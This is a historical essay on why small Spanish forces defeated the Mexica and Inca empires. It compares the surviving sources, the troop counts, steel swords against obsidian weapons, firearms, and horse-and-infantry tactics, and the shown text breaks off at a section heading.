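# Disease, steel, horses and tactics in the Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru

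## The two campaigns and the records of them

In the Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru, small Spanish expeditions, fighting beside much larger Indigenous forces, overthrew the two most powerful states in the Americas. Between 1519 and 1521 Hernán Cortés and his allies defeated the Mexica, who led what most books call the Aztec empire, and destroyed their capital, Tenochtitlan. From 1532 Francisco Pizarro and his allies took over the Inca empire in the Andes. Historians still disagree about why the two empires fell. Some give most weight to steel weapons, horses and guns. Others stress smallpox, surprise, ships and reinforcements, or the Indigenous peoples who joined the Spaniards, and many combine these explanations. All of these historians rely on the same dates and head-counts, some of which are uncertain.

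### Mexico, 1519–1521

Cortés, a settler in Cuba, sailed early in 1519 in defiance of the island's governor, Diego Velázquez. His men fought their first large battle on 25 March at Cintla, in Tabasco on the Gulf coast, and in April they landed near present-day Veracruz. There he founded the town of Vera Cruz and allied himself with the Totonacs, a coastal people who resented paying tribute to the Mexica. Fearing that the governor's friends would sail home and leave him almost alone, he ran his ships aground. On 16 August he set out for the interior with 300 infantry and 15 horsemen, as he told the king in October 1520 in the *Second Letter of Hernando Cortés to Charles V* (electronic edition, 2002).

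His route took him through Tlaxcala, an independent state east of Tenochtitlan and an old enemy of the Mexica. The Tlaxcalans fought him in several pitched battles, then made peace and became his main allies. At Cholula, the next large city, his men massacred a force they suspected of preparing an ambush. On 8 November 1519 they entered Tenochtitlan, which stood on an island in a lake and was joined to the shore by causeways. The Mexica ruler, Moctezuma, let them in, and they took him prisoner soon afterwards.

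In the spring Velázquez sent Pánfilo de Narváez to Mexico with 18 ships and some 900 soldiers to arrest Cortés, who hurried to the coast, beat Narváez in a night attack on 27 May 1520 and took most of the defeated men into his own army. While he was away, Pedro de Alvarado, whom he had left in command in Tenochtitlan, massacred people celebrating a religious festival, and the city rose in revolt. Cortés marched back in on 24 June, a date that editors supply in *Cortes Returns to Tenochtitlan* (2004), an extract from his letter, and came under siege with the men he had left there. Moctezuma died during the fighting, in disputed circumstances. On the night of 30 June, which Spaniards remember as the Noche Triste (sad night), the Spaniards and their allies fled along a causeway and lost most of their force and all their artillery. The survivors fought through a Mexica army at Otumba in July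 and reached Tlaxcala, whose rulers stood by the alliance.

Smallpox spread through central Mexico that year and killed Moctezuma's successor, Cuitláhuac. Cortés rebuilt his army with men, horses and powder from ships that had put in at the coast for other purposes. He marched again at the end of December and made the lakeside city of Texcoco his base. He brought the surrounding towns under control while his carpenters finished thirteen brigantines, small ships with sails and oars, for fighting on the lake. The siege of Tenochtitlan began in May 1521. On 13 August the last Mexica ruler, Cuauhtémoc, surrendered in the ruins of the city.

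### Peru, 1532–1572

When Pizarro's expedition reached Peru, two brothers had just fought a civil war over the Inca throne. Huascar ruled in Cuzco, the capital, as the acknowledged Inca, or ruler. Atahualpa governed the northern frontier province of Quito, and his generals had recently defeated and captured Huascar. The anthropologist R. Alan Covey, in *Reading between the Lines at Cajamarca*, points out that Pizarro already knew from coastal lords and Inca messengers that Huascar had the better claim, but went to meet Atahualpa. On 16 November 1532, in the highland town of Cajamarca, Pizarro's men ambushed Atahualpa and seized him. They killed thousands of his followers without losing a soldier, according to the library note on OUR Heritage's *Reports on the Discovery of Peru*.

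Atahualpa agreed to buy his freedom by filling one large room with gold and two with silver. While his subjects collected the treasure, his captains killed Huascar on the road to Cajamarca. In July 1533 the Spaniards executed Atahualpa on thin evidence of a plot, and Pizarro chose another Inca prince, Tupac Huallpa, to succeed him. Between August and November the Spaniards marched down the highlands to Cuzco with Tupac Huallpa and a large Andean following. The historian Jeremy Mikecz (2026), in *Re-Visualizing History*, counts only five or six Spanish dead on the journey, all of them in one battle at Vilcaconga, a few days short of the capital. Tupac Huallpa died on the way, and Pizarro recognised another royal prince, Manco Inca, in his place.

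In 1536 Manco turned on his Spanish partners. Some of his armies besieged Cuzco while others destroyed four relief expeditions in succession and chased the leader of a fifth back to Lima, the new Spanish capital on the coast. Manco's general Kisu Yupanki then besieged Lima. Both sieges failed, and Manco withdrew to Vilcabamba, in the forested mountains beyond Cuzco, where he and then his sons kept up a small independent Inca state until 1572. That year Spanish troops captured the last ruler, Túpac Amaru, and the viceroy had him beheaded in Cuzco. This was forty years after Cajamarca, whereas Cortés's conquest in Mexico had taken a little over two.

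### Counting the forces

Most of the modern totals below for Mexico come from two short studies. *Tactical Factors in the Spanish Conquest of the Aztecs* (1992), by Douglas Daniel, relies heavily on the memoir of the soldier Bernal Díaz. The other is Justin Lyons's defence of Cortés's generalship for HistoryNet. Cortés recorded his two later musters in his third letter, of 1522, which is in the second volume of *Letters of Cortes* (1908). Modern histories usually give Pizarro 168 men at Cajamarca, 62 of them mounted. A harquebus was an early, slow-loading matchlock gun that one man could fire.

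| Stage | Spaniards | Horses | Guns | Indigenous allies | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing in Mexico, spring 1519 | 508 soldiers and 100 sailors, or 553 and 110 | 16 | 14 cannon, 13 harquebuses | None yet on the mainland | Daniel; HistoryNet |
| March inland, August 1519 | 300 infantry, 15 horsemen | 15 | No figure | Some Totonacs; later several thousand Tlaxcalans | Cortés; Daniel |
| Narváez's men, most of whom joined Cortés in May 1520 | About 900 | 80 | Heavy guns, 80 harquebuses | No figure | HistoryNet |
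| Muster at Tlaxcala, December 1520 | 550 infantry, 40 horsemen | 40 | 8 or 9 field guns, very little powder | Tlaxcalan warriors, no figure | Cortés |
| Muster at Texcoco, April 1521, before the siege | 700-odd swordsmen, 118 bowmen and harquebusiers, 86 horsemen | 86 | 18 cannon | More than 75,000 | Cortés |
| Cajamarca, November 1532 | About 168 | 62 | A few | No figure | Usual modern count |
| March to Cuzco, August–November 1533 | 300 to 500 | No figure | No figure | Probably over 10,000, porters and servants included | Mikecz |
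| Siege of Cuzco, 1536 | About 200 | No figure | No figure | Thousands | Mikecz |

Accounts of the landing in Mexico give either 13 or 16 horses. Daniel counts 16 horses in the expedition and 13 horsemen in the battle at Cintla, so the smaller figure probably includes only the riders who fought that day. Even that number is doubtful, because the town officials of Vera Cruz put ten riders in the battle when they wrote to the king in 1519. Editors print their letter as the first of the *Letters of Cortes*. That August, Cortés accounted for 17 horses, 15 on the march and two at Vera Cruz. These are the best-documented animals in the war, though no explanation of the conquest depends on a difference of six horses.

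Cortés's counts of his own men look sound where one can check them. He mustered a little over 900 Spaniards at Texcoco, and the numbers he gave for the three land camps and the brigantines also add up to about 900. Lyons's figure of 1,300 Spaniards at the start of the final assault is hard to reconcile with these counts.

Cortés probably understated the number of dead on the Noche Triste. He reported losing 150 Spaniards, 45 horses and 2,000 allies, the figures given at the end of *Cortes on La Noche Triste or the Night of Sorrows* (2004). An old English-language *History of Mexico* instead uses the figures of Francisco López de Gómara, Cortés's secretary in later life: 450 Spaniards, more than 4,000 allies and 46 horses. Cortés's own musters also suggest higher losses than he reported. In December 1520 he had 590 men at Tlaxcala and 60 more in a garrison nearby, and on Lyons's account at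 least 150 of these had landed since the retreat. That leaves about 500 survivors from an army that had absorbed most of Narváez's 900 men. Some men had stayed on the coast and others died in the street fighting or on the road, but that still leaves a gap of several hundred. Cortés was explaining to his king how he had lost a city and a fortune in gold, which gave him a strong reason to keep the number down.

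The accounts also disagree on dates. Lyons puts the battle of Otumba on 7 July 1520, the more common date, and Daniel on 14 July. Cortés gave no date in the account that appears as *Spaniards Fight Their Way Back to Tlaxcala* (2004). Daniel also has the Spaniards crossing into Tlaxcala on 20 August 1519, four days after they set out, but Cortés described about a week of marching and then eight days of waiting in one valley, which puts the crossing at the end of the month. Lyons gives the length of the siege as 80 days and Daniel as 90. This discrepancy may come from Cortés, who wrote that two of his divisions left Texcoco on 10 May, after he had organised them on the second day after Pentecost. Pentecost fell on 19 May that year, so his dates conflict, and the later start fits 80 days better.

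There are no musters for the Indigenous armies. The officials of Vera Cruz reported that 400 Spaniards had beaten 40,000 warriors in Tabasco, a total they attributed to the defeated chiefs; another conquistador, Andrés de Tapia, gave 48,000. The editor of the letters quotes the Mexican historian Orozco y Berra, who read such figures as a way of expressing a multitude, not as a count. Of Otumba, Cortés wrote only that the enemy covered the ground on every side. The figures for his allies need the same caution. The 75,000 at the siege is the sum of three round numbers ("more than" 25,000, 20,000 and 30,000), and Cortés got the figure of 50,000 Tlaxcalans among his reinforcements from their own captains.

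In Peru nobody, Spanish or Andean, estimated the size of the column that marched to Cuzco, so Mikecz worked it out from indirect evidence. The Spaniards carefully recorded at least 17,000 kilograms of gold and silver, which alone would have taken a thousand or more porters to carry. He added warriors, cooks, servants and the retinue of a crowned Inca, and estimated more than 10,000 people, though the true figure could be much higher or lower.

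### Who wrote the records, and what they wanted

The historian Camilla Townsend's *Burying the White Gods* (2003) calls Cortés's letters the only documents undoubtedly written during the conquest of Mexico by someone who was certainly there. But Cortés had disobeyed a royal governor and needed the king's forgiveness, so he wrote as a loyal servant handing over a realm fit to make Charles an emperor a second time. He warned that he had lost his papers in the flight from Tenochtitlan and might get names and times wrong. Some small details did change. In 1520 he wrote that he was building 12 brigantines, according to the passage in PBS's *The Fall of the Aztecs*, but in 1522 he recalled having begun 13. Printers in Seville published the second letter in 1522 and the third in 1523, according to the introduction to Cortés's *Despatches*, so his version reached readers long before anyone else's.

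López de Gómara never crossed the Atlantic. He had served Cortés as chaplain and secretary, and his history of 1552 made Cortés a hero. He was one of the first to claim in print that the Mexicans took the Spaniards for gods, a story for which Townsend finds little evidence. He also credited the victory in Tabasco to a saint's miraculous help. Bernal Díaz, who had fought there, answered drily that the apostles may well have appeared but that he, a sinner, had not been worthy to see them.

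Díaz wrote in old age, in the 1560s, as a landholder in Guatemala. He wanted the common soldiers, himself included, to share the credit, and he supplied more detail about the fighting than anyone else. Much of what historians think they know about tactics comes from his memory of events some forty years earlier. According to the introduction to Díaz del Castillo's *The Discovery And Conquest Of Mexico 1517 1521*, readers long trusted the printed book as the fullest chronicle, although its first editor, Remón, had extensively corrupted the manuscript.

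According to Townsend, no Indigenous account survives from the 1520s or 1530s. The longest later one is Book 12 of the Florentine Codex, an encyclopedia of Mexican life organised by the Franciscan friar Bernardino de Sahagún. His Indigenous assistants interviewed old men in the 1550s and wrote down their answers in Nahuatl, the language of the Mexica. Townsend follows the historian James Lockhart in treating Book 12 almost as two documents. The part up to the festival massacre of 1520 is full of comets, omens and a terrified Moctezuma, while the part from the uprising onwards is close to a military log. The informants were old enough to have fought in the streets as young men, but they had never sat in Moctezuma's council. The assistants came from the priestly and noble families whom people blamed for not foreseeing the invasion, and a story about omens cleared their elders of that blame.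 So the second part is much more reliable on the fighting than the first is on Moctezuma's state of mind.

The Annals of Tlatelolco, a shorter Nahuatl chronicle, come from the city that shared the island with Tenochtitlan. Their anonymous writers praised the Tlatelolcans for fighting to the end and had little good to say of their neighbours. Scholars long dated the text to 1528, which would make it almost contemporary with the conquest. If Townsend is right that Nahuatl writing in the Roman alphabet begins in the 1540s, that date is more than a decade too early.

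Almost all the evidence for the opening of the war in Peru comes from the invaders. *Reports on the Discovery of Peru* (Xeres, Astete and colleagues, 1970 reprint) collects accounts by Pizarro's secretary, his brother Hernando and the man who recorded the division of the ransom, among others. Covey finds two claims running through the early chronicles: that Pizarro was spreading Christianity, and that he was serving the king. Both needed some defending, because only one friar was still with Pizarro at Cajamarca, and Pizarro had repeatedly broken his royal contract by bringing the wrong men and failing to found the coastal settlement it required. Mikecz notes that these accounts name just two Indigenous companions on the march to Cuzco and give no number for the rest. A reader who relied on them alone would wrongly conclude that a few hundred Spaniards crossed the Andes by themselves.

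Titu Cusi, a son of Manco Inca, dictated the best-known Inca reply to the Spanish accounts at Vilcabamba in 1570. He addressed it to the Spanish crown, hoping for recognition of his title and better terms, and said that his father had welcomed the Spaniards and that they had robbed and abused him in return. Titu Cusi had been a small child in 1536. His account is indispensable on Manco's grievances, but it is as partisan as the Spanish ones on troop numbers and on who had the better claim in the civil war.

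### Three things "victory" can mean

Historians who argue over why the Spaniards won are sometimes explaining different events. Some may mean a battle, such as Cintla or Otumba. Others may mean the overthrow of an empire, which has a clear date in Mexico, 13 August 1521, but not in Peru, where it could be dated to the entry into Cuzco in 1533, the failure of Manco's sieges or the fall of Vilcabamba in 1572. Still others may mean Spain's hold on the territory, which lasted in both countries until the 1820s.

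Victory in battle did not always bring control of an empire. The Mexica won the Noche Triste but lost their empire fourteen months later, and Manco's generals destroyed four Spanish columns but could not recover Cuzco. On the Spanish side, Covey argues that the men who seized Atahualpa knew they had not conquered an empire and saw themselves as taking a noble hostage for ransom, as Spanish troops had done with the king of France in 1525. Afterwards, Pizarro crowned a new Inca instead of claiming the country outright.

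The causes also mattered at different stages and over different lengths of time. Smallpox reached Mexico in 1520, so it could not have helped Cortés at Cintla or against the Tlaxcalans in 1519, whatever its later effect on the defenders of Tenochtitlan. A cavalry charge could decide a battle on open ground, but it does not explain how a few thousand colonists governed millions of people. Ships from Spain and the Caribbean made little difference within any single battle, but over a year they brought enough men to replace an army, and over generations they brought the settlers and officials without whom there would have been no colony.

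## Steel swords, armour and firearms

Spaniards carried steel blades into every fight of both wars, even when they lacked horses, dry powder or allies. Some historians therefore treat the sword as the basis of the Spaniards' other advantages. Whether they are right depends largely on how men with swords, shields and helmets fared in close combat against warriors with Mexican or Andean weapons.

### Sword against macuahuitl

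The best-known hand weapon of central Mexico was the macuahuitl, a flat wooden bat with short blades of obsidian, a volcanic glass, glued into a groove along each edge. González Rizo (2024), in *La variante tonalteca del macuahuitl durante el Posclásico tardío*, distinguishes a one-handed kind, 60 to 70 centimetres long, from a two-handed kind of about 1.2 metres. A Spanish sword could be up to 95 centimetres long. It easily outreached the one-handed macuahuitl but not the two-handed one, which left no hand free for a shield.

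How each weapon could be used mattered more than its length. A macuahuitl could cut but not stab, so a warrior had to swing it, which took room and exposed his arm. A Spaniard could cut too, but in a crush he could also thrust from behind his shield, keeping the full length of the blade in front of him and concentrating the force on a small point. Quilted cotton, the usual body armour on the Mexican side, protected well against arrows but badly against a steel point. *Eyewitness Descriptions of Mesoamerican Swords* (Roper, 1996) reprints a passage in which Bernal Díaz recalled that, during the war with Tlaxcala, stout thrusts drove back the charging swordsmen, who then closed in less often than they had in the previous battle.

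The obsidian edge impressed Spaniards who faced it. Díaz thought the swords in Moctezuma's armoury cut much better than Spanish ones. He described how Tlaxcalan warriors seized the lance of a horseman, Pedro de Morón, and slashed his mare's neck until the head hung by the skin. Andrés de Tapia and Francisco de Aguilar, two other conquistadors, each told of two horses lost to two blows, perhaps in the same skirmish. Roper gathered these extracts to support an argument about swords in the Book of Mormon, but they are quotations from published translations and can be used without accepting his argument.

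Modern experiments suggest that the edge was as sharp as these men thought but much less durable. In one, an experimenter made two pine replicas, each 70 centimetres long and weighing a little under half a kilogram, fitted them with obsidian and struck the carcass of a 31-kilogram sheep three times. Two chopping blows, to the ribs and the throat, opened cuts mostly 2 to 5 millimetres deep, and about a centimetre at the deepest, and knocked out nearly all the blades. The third stroke, a circular slice across the back of the neck, went in 2 centimetres, cut into the vertebrae and left enough of the edge in place for two or three more blows. Every wound had splinters of obsidian in it. The experimenter concluded that nobody could have beheaded a man, let alone a horse, with such a weapon.

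The test consisted of only three blows on one carcass, and the replicas may have been poorer than the originals. Pine is light, and a heavier bat swung with both hands would hit much harder. The experimenter could not identify the tree that Mexican armourers used for glue, and substituted beeswax, pine resin and ash. Díaz claimed that the Tlaxcalans' blades were set so firmly that no one could break them or pull them out. A neck wound can also kill a horse without severing its head. The conquistadors probably saw real, fatal cuts and exaggerated them somewhat.

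González Rizo tested whether a macuahuitl could be used for stabbing. Tlaxcalan artists had drawn a warrior with a pointed one at Tonalá, in western Mexico, where Spaniards and Tlaxcalans fought in 1530, and he suspected that its owner could thrust with it as a Spaniard did with a sword. He made two replicas about 60 centimetres long, one of pine and one of mesquite, and a third 101 centimetres long that weighed 1.1 kilograms. The point splintered easily, and he dropped the idea. The shape seems instead to have improved the balance, so that a warrior could recover more quickly after a blow. González Rizo also describes the macuahuitl as a weapon for attack only, because it could not take a direct impact as a sword could, and a warrior who parried steel with it risked losing its obsidian edge.

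Neither experimenter tried a steel sword on the same target or covered the target with cotton armour, so the gap between the two weapons has not been measured. Steel clearly had the advantage in a long fight, though, because a macuahuitl was at its best for the first few strokes, while a swordsman could go on cutting and thrusting with much the same blade all day.

### Clubs, slings and what the Spaniards wore

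Andean soldiers' weapons were made more for smashing than for cutting. War History Online's *The Defining Features of Incan Warfare*, a popular account, lists a heavy two-handed club with five or six projecting points, axes too blunt to cut off a limb, and lances with tips of bronze, copper or sharpened wood. Their armour suited wars against people with similar weapons. TheCollector's *The Inca Empire*, also written for general readers, describes armour of cotton, hide, palm, wood and metal discs that stopped spears and arrows while letting an army move quickly.

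A club kills most reliably by breaking the skull, which a steel helmet protects. Diamond (1997), in *The Conquest of the Incas*, an excerpt from *Guns, Germs, and Steel*, argues that Andean clubs could batter and wound Spaniards and their horses but rarely killed them, since helmets and metal armour usually absorbed the blow. Quilted Andean armour gave no protection against swords, lances and daggers. The sling may have been the most dangerous Andean weapon for a man in a helmet. It threw egg-sized stones from beyond the reach of Spanish swords and lances, and War History Online credits it with enough force to crack a skull or snap a Spanish sword.

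Some Spaniards wore quilted cotton instead of metal armour. *Plata y sangre* (Espino López, 2019), a history of the conquest of Peru and the Spanish civil wars that followed, retells a conversation recorded by Pizarro's secretary, Francisco de Jerez. Shortly before Cajamarca, a coastal lord acting as a Spanish envoy told a relative of Atahualpa that the invaders' foot soldiers had wooden shields, strong jackets of quilted cotton and swords that could cut a man in half. The relative was not impressed and pointed out that the Spaniards were few, that their horses had no armour and that they had only two cannon. Díaz remembered that the expedition to Mexico also had cotton jackets made in Cuba before it sailed.

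Some Spaniards certainly had mail or plate, but others wore cotton armour, as their opponents did. Accounts of the conquests usually emphasise the metal. Camilla Townsend writes in *Burying the White Gods* that metal armour left Europeans nearly impervious to arrows, and the old men whose memories fill Book 12 of the Florentine Codex described at length the iron on the Spaniards' bodies and heads and their iron swords and lances. Where both sides wore cotton, however, only helmets and shields gave the Spaniards better protection. Most of their advantage came from their blades, because cotton gave considerable protection against Indigenous weapons but very little against swords.

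### Fighting for hours

Only the men at the front of a hand-to-hand battle can strike. If a hundred Spaniards held a line and each had two attackers within reach, two hundred warriors would be fighting at any moment, even with ten thousand behind them. The larger army could keep replacing those two hundred, but the Spaniards had hardly anyone in reserve. Each Spaniard had to hold his place against one opponent after another, so their survival depended on how often wounds put men out of action.

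Spanish accounts report many wounded men but few deaths. Díaz described a fight at a difficult pass in which warriors with macuahuitls killed two soldiers and a horse and wounded almost everyone else. According to Townsend, Cortés recorded the first death in his company in the campaign of early 1521, from wounds, only after several weeks and numerous battles. The wounded could usually fight again, so the force stayed much the same size from one day to the next. No exact ratio of losses is possible, because conquistadors had reason to play down their own, as Cortés did after the Noche Triste, and nobody counted the enemy's dead. But a force of a few hundred could not have fought so often if it had been losing even ten men a day.

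Townsend argues that Moctezuma could not risk an open battle near his capital in 1519, even if his larger army would eventually have won, because enormous casualties would have ruined him politically. His subject towns put up with Mexica arrogance in exchange for peace and closeness to power.

Another possible reason for the low number of Spanish dead is that Mexican warriors wanted prisoners for sacrifice and held back from killing. Díaz believed something similar about the Tlaxcalans, who in one attack seemed to him certain of carrying men off. But Townsend, following the historian Inga Clendinnen, rejects this explanation for the last campaign against Tenochtitlan. The Mexica there did not fight to take captives, and when they had the chance they killed Spaniards with a blow to the back of the head, as they did criminals. When they did sacrifice prisoners, they did it to frighten the Spaniards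 who were near enough to watch. The desire for captives may have saved some lives in the earlier fighting in Mexico, but it cannot explain why few Spaniards died in Peru.

Matthew Restall, a historian of colonial Latin America, makes the strongest case for the sword. In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, excerpted in Far Outliers' *Germs and Steel, Not Guns, Aided Early Conquistadors* (2012), he calls it the one weapon whose effectiveness is beyond doubt, worth more than a horse, a gun and a mastiff put together. He argues that the sword was longer and less brittle than obsidian weapons, and longer and sharper than Andean clubs and copper-tipped axes, so a Spaniard could fight for hours and kill many opponents while suffering only bruises and light flesh wounds. He adds that Pizarro preferred to fight on foot, where he could handle his sword better, and that the main chronicles repeatedly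 describe slaughter by sword.

To support this, Restall quotes the military historian John Guilmartin, whose chapter "The cutting edge" covers the war in Peru from 1532 to 1539 (in Andrien and Adorno, eds., *Transatlantic encounters*, 1991). Guilmartin denied that any single factor explained Spanish success in combat, but he wrote that the other Spanish advantages worked "within a tactical matrix" that depended on hand-held slashing and piercing weapons.

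In his view, steel gave the Spaniards the time and space to use their other advantages, even if it did not kill most of the people who died in either war. A horse could carry a man into a crowd, but the charge did lasting damage only if he had a weapon that could kill. A gunner took minutes to reload and needed swordsmen to protect him while he did so. A surprise attack on a ruler succeeded only if a few men could cut through his attendants before the rest of the army reacted. Allies could rescue a small force only if it was still alive when they arrived.

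Restall's ranking of the sword above the horse goes further than the Guilmartin sentence he quotes. Guilmartin's claim is about hand-held piercing weapons, which include the horseman's lance, so it covers cavalry as well as swordsmen. Samuel Edgerton, an art historian who reviewed Restall's book in Times Higher Education (*Heroics of social climbing cowboys*, 2004), agreed about the sword but thought Restall badly underrated the mounted lancer.

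An earlier expedition gives a rough test of how Spanish swords fared without horses. In 1517 Francisco Hernández de Córdoba landed at Champotón, on the west coast of Yucatán, with swords, crossbows and a few guns, but no horses or local allies. In Roper's extracts, Díaz, who was there, describes warriors in cotton armour down to the knees, carrying bows, lances, shields, slings and what looked like two-handed swords. They shot first and then fought hand to hand. By his account more than fifty Spaniards died, about half the expedition. This was only one battle, and the landing party was small, thirsty and surrounded, but the defeat counts against the idea that steel swords alone made a Spanish company safe.

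### Cannon, harquebuses and crossbows

Firearms were scarce at the start of both conquests. Cortés landed with 13 harquebuses, and Pizarro had a dozen by Diamond's count. Espino López puts the rate of fire at one shot every two to five minutes. He cites estimates that up to half of all attempts misfired and that a harquebus lost accuracy beyond about sixty metres. At that rate, Cortés's 13 guns could have fired between 156 and 390 shots an hour without misfires, and perhaps half as many with them.

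Skilled harquebusiers could fire faster. An eyewitness of the 1525 battle of Pavia, in Italy, wrote that Charles V's harquebusiers kept spare balls in their mouths and several matches alight, and that they fired seven to ten shots each. Neither Cortés nor Pizarro had as many trained harquebusiers or as much powder.

Restall has a low opinion of guns because they were scarce, unsuited to the climate and awkward to use. Spaniards often fought in tropical and subtropical regions, where humidity made powder too wet to fire, and the long barrel needed a support. He notes that Bernardo de Vargas Machuca recommended the harquebus for wars in the Americas, but gave such detailed advice on keeping it dry, undamaged and safe that he might have discouraged readers from taking one. Europeans had not yet developed volley fire, in which ranks take turns to shoot and reload, and expeditions seldom had enough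 guns to make it worthwhile. A man with a harquebus was lucky to fire one shot before he had to use it as a club or drop it and draw his sword.

Spaniards in the Americas mostly took light cannon because they had to move them overland, without roads fit for wheels or rivers deep enough for boats. Espino López lists falconets, which fired balls of two to four pounds, and versos, which fired balls of one to three pounds. European siege guns fired balls of forty or fifty pounds. The light pieces could tear gaps in a crowd but were of little use against stone walls. Before the siege of Tenochtitlan, which lasted about eighty days, Cortés had three heavy iron guns, fifteen small bronze ones and ten hundredweight of powder, roughly half a tonne.

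The crossbow had fewer drawbacks. It used no powder, was easier to shoot than a harquebus and struck with great force. Indigenous auxiliaries could also make thousands of bolts at a time when necessary. When Francisco Pizarro sent 150 infantry to relieve Cuzco, 40 of them were crossbowmen. Espino López finds that the crossbow stayed useful in the Americas for decades while harquebusiers were replacing crossbowmen in Europe, and that firearms replaced it almost completely only from the 1570s. But according to a chronicler he quotes, some lizard and manatee hide shields on the Amazon were tough enough to stop a bolt.

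Townsend rates these weapons much higher than Restall does. She writes that harquebus balls and crossbow bolts pierced cotton armour and let Spaniards kill from a distance. Indigenous archers could shoot six times as fast as a Spanish gunner, but she thinks this did them little good against metal armour. She relies mainly on the military historian Ross Hassig, citing his *Mexico and the Spanish Conquest* (1994) for the whole comparison, but also draws on Nahuatl accounts of the war. Men interviewed for the Florentine Codex remembered bolts that hummed through the air and passed right through a body, and guns that killed without warning when they hit the head, chest or belly. The Annals of Tlatelolco also describe Indigenous war leaders dying from guns and iron bolts.

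Restall is mostly concerned with how often guns were fired, and Townsend with what happened when they were. Few shots, each likely to kill, would fit the evidence on both sides. Location also matters, because damp powder was a serious handicap on the coast and in the lowlands, while the Nahuatl memories come from Tenochtitlan, more than two thousand metres above sea level. The siege did run through the rainy season, however. Only about one in eight of Cortés's Spaniards at the siege carried a crossbow or harquebus, and most of the rest fought with sword and shield.

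Cortés told the king that during the fighting in Tenochtitlan in June 1520, the gunners had no need to aim because the crowd in front of them was so dense. A shot might kill ten or twelve men, but others closed the gap at once, as if it had done no harm. The guns could briefly kill faster than any sword, but they did not stop the attack.

The noise and surprise of firearms gave the Spanish some added advantage in the early weeks. Díaz describes how Cortés lent his coastal allies an old, scarred, one-eyed Basque soldier named Heredia, who fired into the air as he marched so that the people ahead would hear him coming. The effect wore off. In Díaz's account, Moctezuma laughed at the tales of Spanish thunder and lightning, and during the siege canoemen learned to zigzag so fast that gunners on the brigantines could not take aim.

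In Peru, harquebuses became decisive once there were enough of them. After the Spaniards began fighting each other there in 1537, their commanders brought many more harquebuses to the field, and at Huarina in 1547 Francisco de Carvajal, a veteran of Pavia, won a battle for Gonzalo Pizarro largely through harquebus fire. Espino López treats this fighting among Spaniards as a different kind of war from the invasion of the Inca empire. The guns used at Huarina were much the same as those that had been marginal at Cajamarca fifteen years earlier, which suggests that the shortage of guns and powder had mattered more than any defect in the gun.

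### Where steel did not help

Swords were useless against enemies out of reach. Inca roads climbed mountainsides by long, straight flights of stone steps, which suited llamas and people on foot but forced horsemen to dismount and lead their animals. Inca soldiers learned to wait at the top and throw stones down on the men climbing. On the way to Cajamarca, Pizarro's party climbed to a fort above one such path, and Jerez thought that a few Christians could have held it against a great army. Atahualpa left it undefended. His successors learned from that, and in 1536 Manco Inca's generals destroyed Spanish relief columns by trapping them in ravines and attacking from the slopes. In Mexico, Townsend counts at least two occasions on which warriors ambushed and killed more than forty Spaniards in gorges.

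The flat roofs of Tenochtitlan had the same effect as the mountainsides. In June 1520 the defenders threw so many stones from the housetops that the Spaniards could not hold the streets below. Cortés's carpenters built three wooden shelters, each large enough for twenty men to advance inside, but stones damaged those too. Hassig, whom Townsend cites, notes that slingstones killed a few Spaniards and that others died when minor wounds became infected, so some of the light wounds on which Restall's argument depends could prove fatal.

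The Mexica also used captured steel. After the Noche Triste, Díaz saw Mexica captains carrying long lances with blades made from swords they had taken on the causeway, and during the siege he and his companions fought off men with captured swords while trying to rescue a launch. A sword blade on a pole let a warrior thrust, which the macuahuitl did not, and gave him a longer reach than his opponent. Other captured weapons were harder to use. When the Mexica made captured crossbowmen shoot, or perhaps teach others to shoot, the bolts went astray, and they sank a captured cannon in the lake because they had neither the powder nor the training to fire it. They could not make steel, so they had only the swords they took from the Spaniards.

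The most general limit was fatigue. A Spaniard could fight for hours, as Restall says, but his opponents could fight in relays for days. Restall claims only that swords let Spaniards hold out until allies saved them, not that swords could win a war. In June 1520 the allies inside Tenochtitlan were too few to save them. Cortés wrote of one sortie in which the enemy wounded fifty or sixty of his men and killed none, about as good a result as steel and armour could give. He fought until nightfall, then went back to his quarters because his men were exhausted. Within days he had abandoned the city.

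## Horses and close-order infantry

A few hundred swordsmen could hold off a much larger army for hours, but they could not drive it from the field. Douglas Daniel argued that the Spaniards relied on horsemen for that. He complained that historians had explained the conquest of Mexico by Mexica beliefs or Spanish weapons and had hardly looked at how each side arranged and moved its troops. He credited the Spanish victories in the field both to infantry in close order, who stood and moved shoulder to shoulder so that each man protected his neighbour, and to cavalry that could scatter large bodies of warriors on open ground.

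### How foot and horse worked together

Daniel argues that the foot soldiers held the enemy in place. Warriors who attacked a solid block of shields either pressed against its front or spread out to surround it, and both movements exposed their own flanks and backs. Small parties of riders charged through them, turned and charged again. Díaz recalled that before the battles with Tlaxcala, Cortés ordered the riders to ride in threes at a half-gallop and aim their lances at the face. The riders could break up a company without killing many people, because a warrior could not fight a swordsman in front of him while watching for a lance behind him. Once a company lost its order, it soon stopped fighting as a unit. The infantry also gave the riders somewhere safe to return to.

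Daniel calls cavalry the "arm of decision" in the conquest, but he denies that it could have won alone. There were too few horses, and much of the fighting happened where they were of little use. Infantry and Indigenous allies had to pin the enemy down and fight where horses could not go. In Tabasco and Tlaxcala, before Cortés had many allies, the enemy surrounded the Spaniards more easily and sometimes left them no room to move.

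By European standards this was an old-fashioned way to use horses. Blocks of infantry with pikes had ended the dominance of the armoured knight, and Machiavelli, in his *Art of War* of 1521, wanted no more than 300 horsemen in a regiment of 6,000, mainly to chase a fleeing enemy. Cortés had 40 horsemen among 590 men at the end of 1520, about 7 per cent compared with Machiavelli's 5, so his share of cavalry was not unusually large. He could use his horsemen in the older way because the infantry he faced had neither the weapons nor the training to stand against a charge.

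Daniel's case for the infantry is weaker. He describes the Spaniards as tightly drilled and traces their methods to the Italian wars, where Gonzalo Fernández de Córdoba had combined pikemen, gunners and swordsmen in units that supported each other. But the crown did not standardise the Spanish regiment, the tercio, until 1534, and few of Cortés's men seem to have served in Italy. Espino López quotes Díaz on "three or four" veterans of Italy who swore during the flight from Tenochtitlan that they had never seen such fierce fighting. Matt Lakeman's blog essay *Conquest of the Incas*, based on a popular history by Kim MacQuarrie, describes most of Pizarro's men as sailors, merchants, blacksmiths and masons who had bought their equipment on credit.

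These men kept their ranks, whatever their training. Díaz wrote that any soldier who left the formation to chase a captain was wounded at once, and that once, when half surrounded, the Spaniards turned, closed up and drove the attackers off shoulder to shoulder. López de Gómara recorded nine companies of sixty foot and four squadrons of ten horse at Tlaxcala, which almost exactly matches Cortés's own muster. Men who had spent a year fighting together, and who knew what happened to stragglers, may have needed little formal drill to stay in line.

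### The Mexica companies

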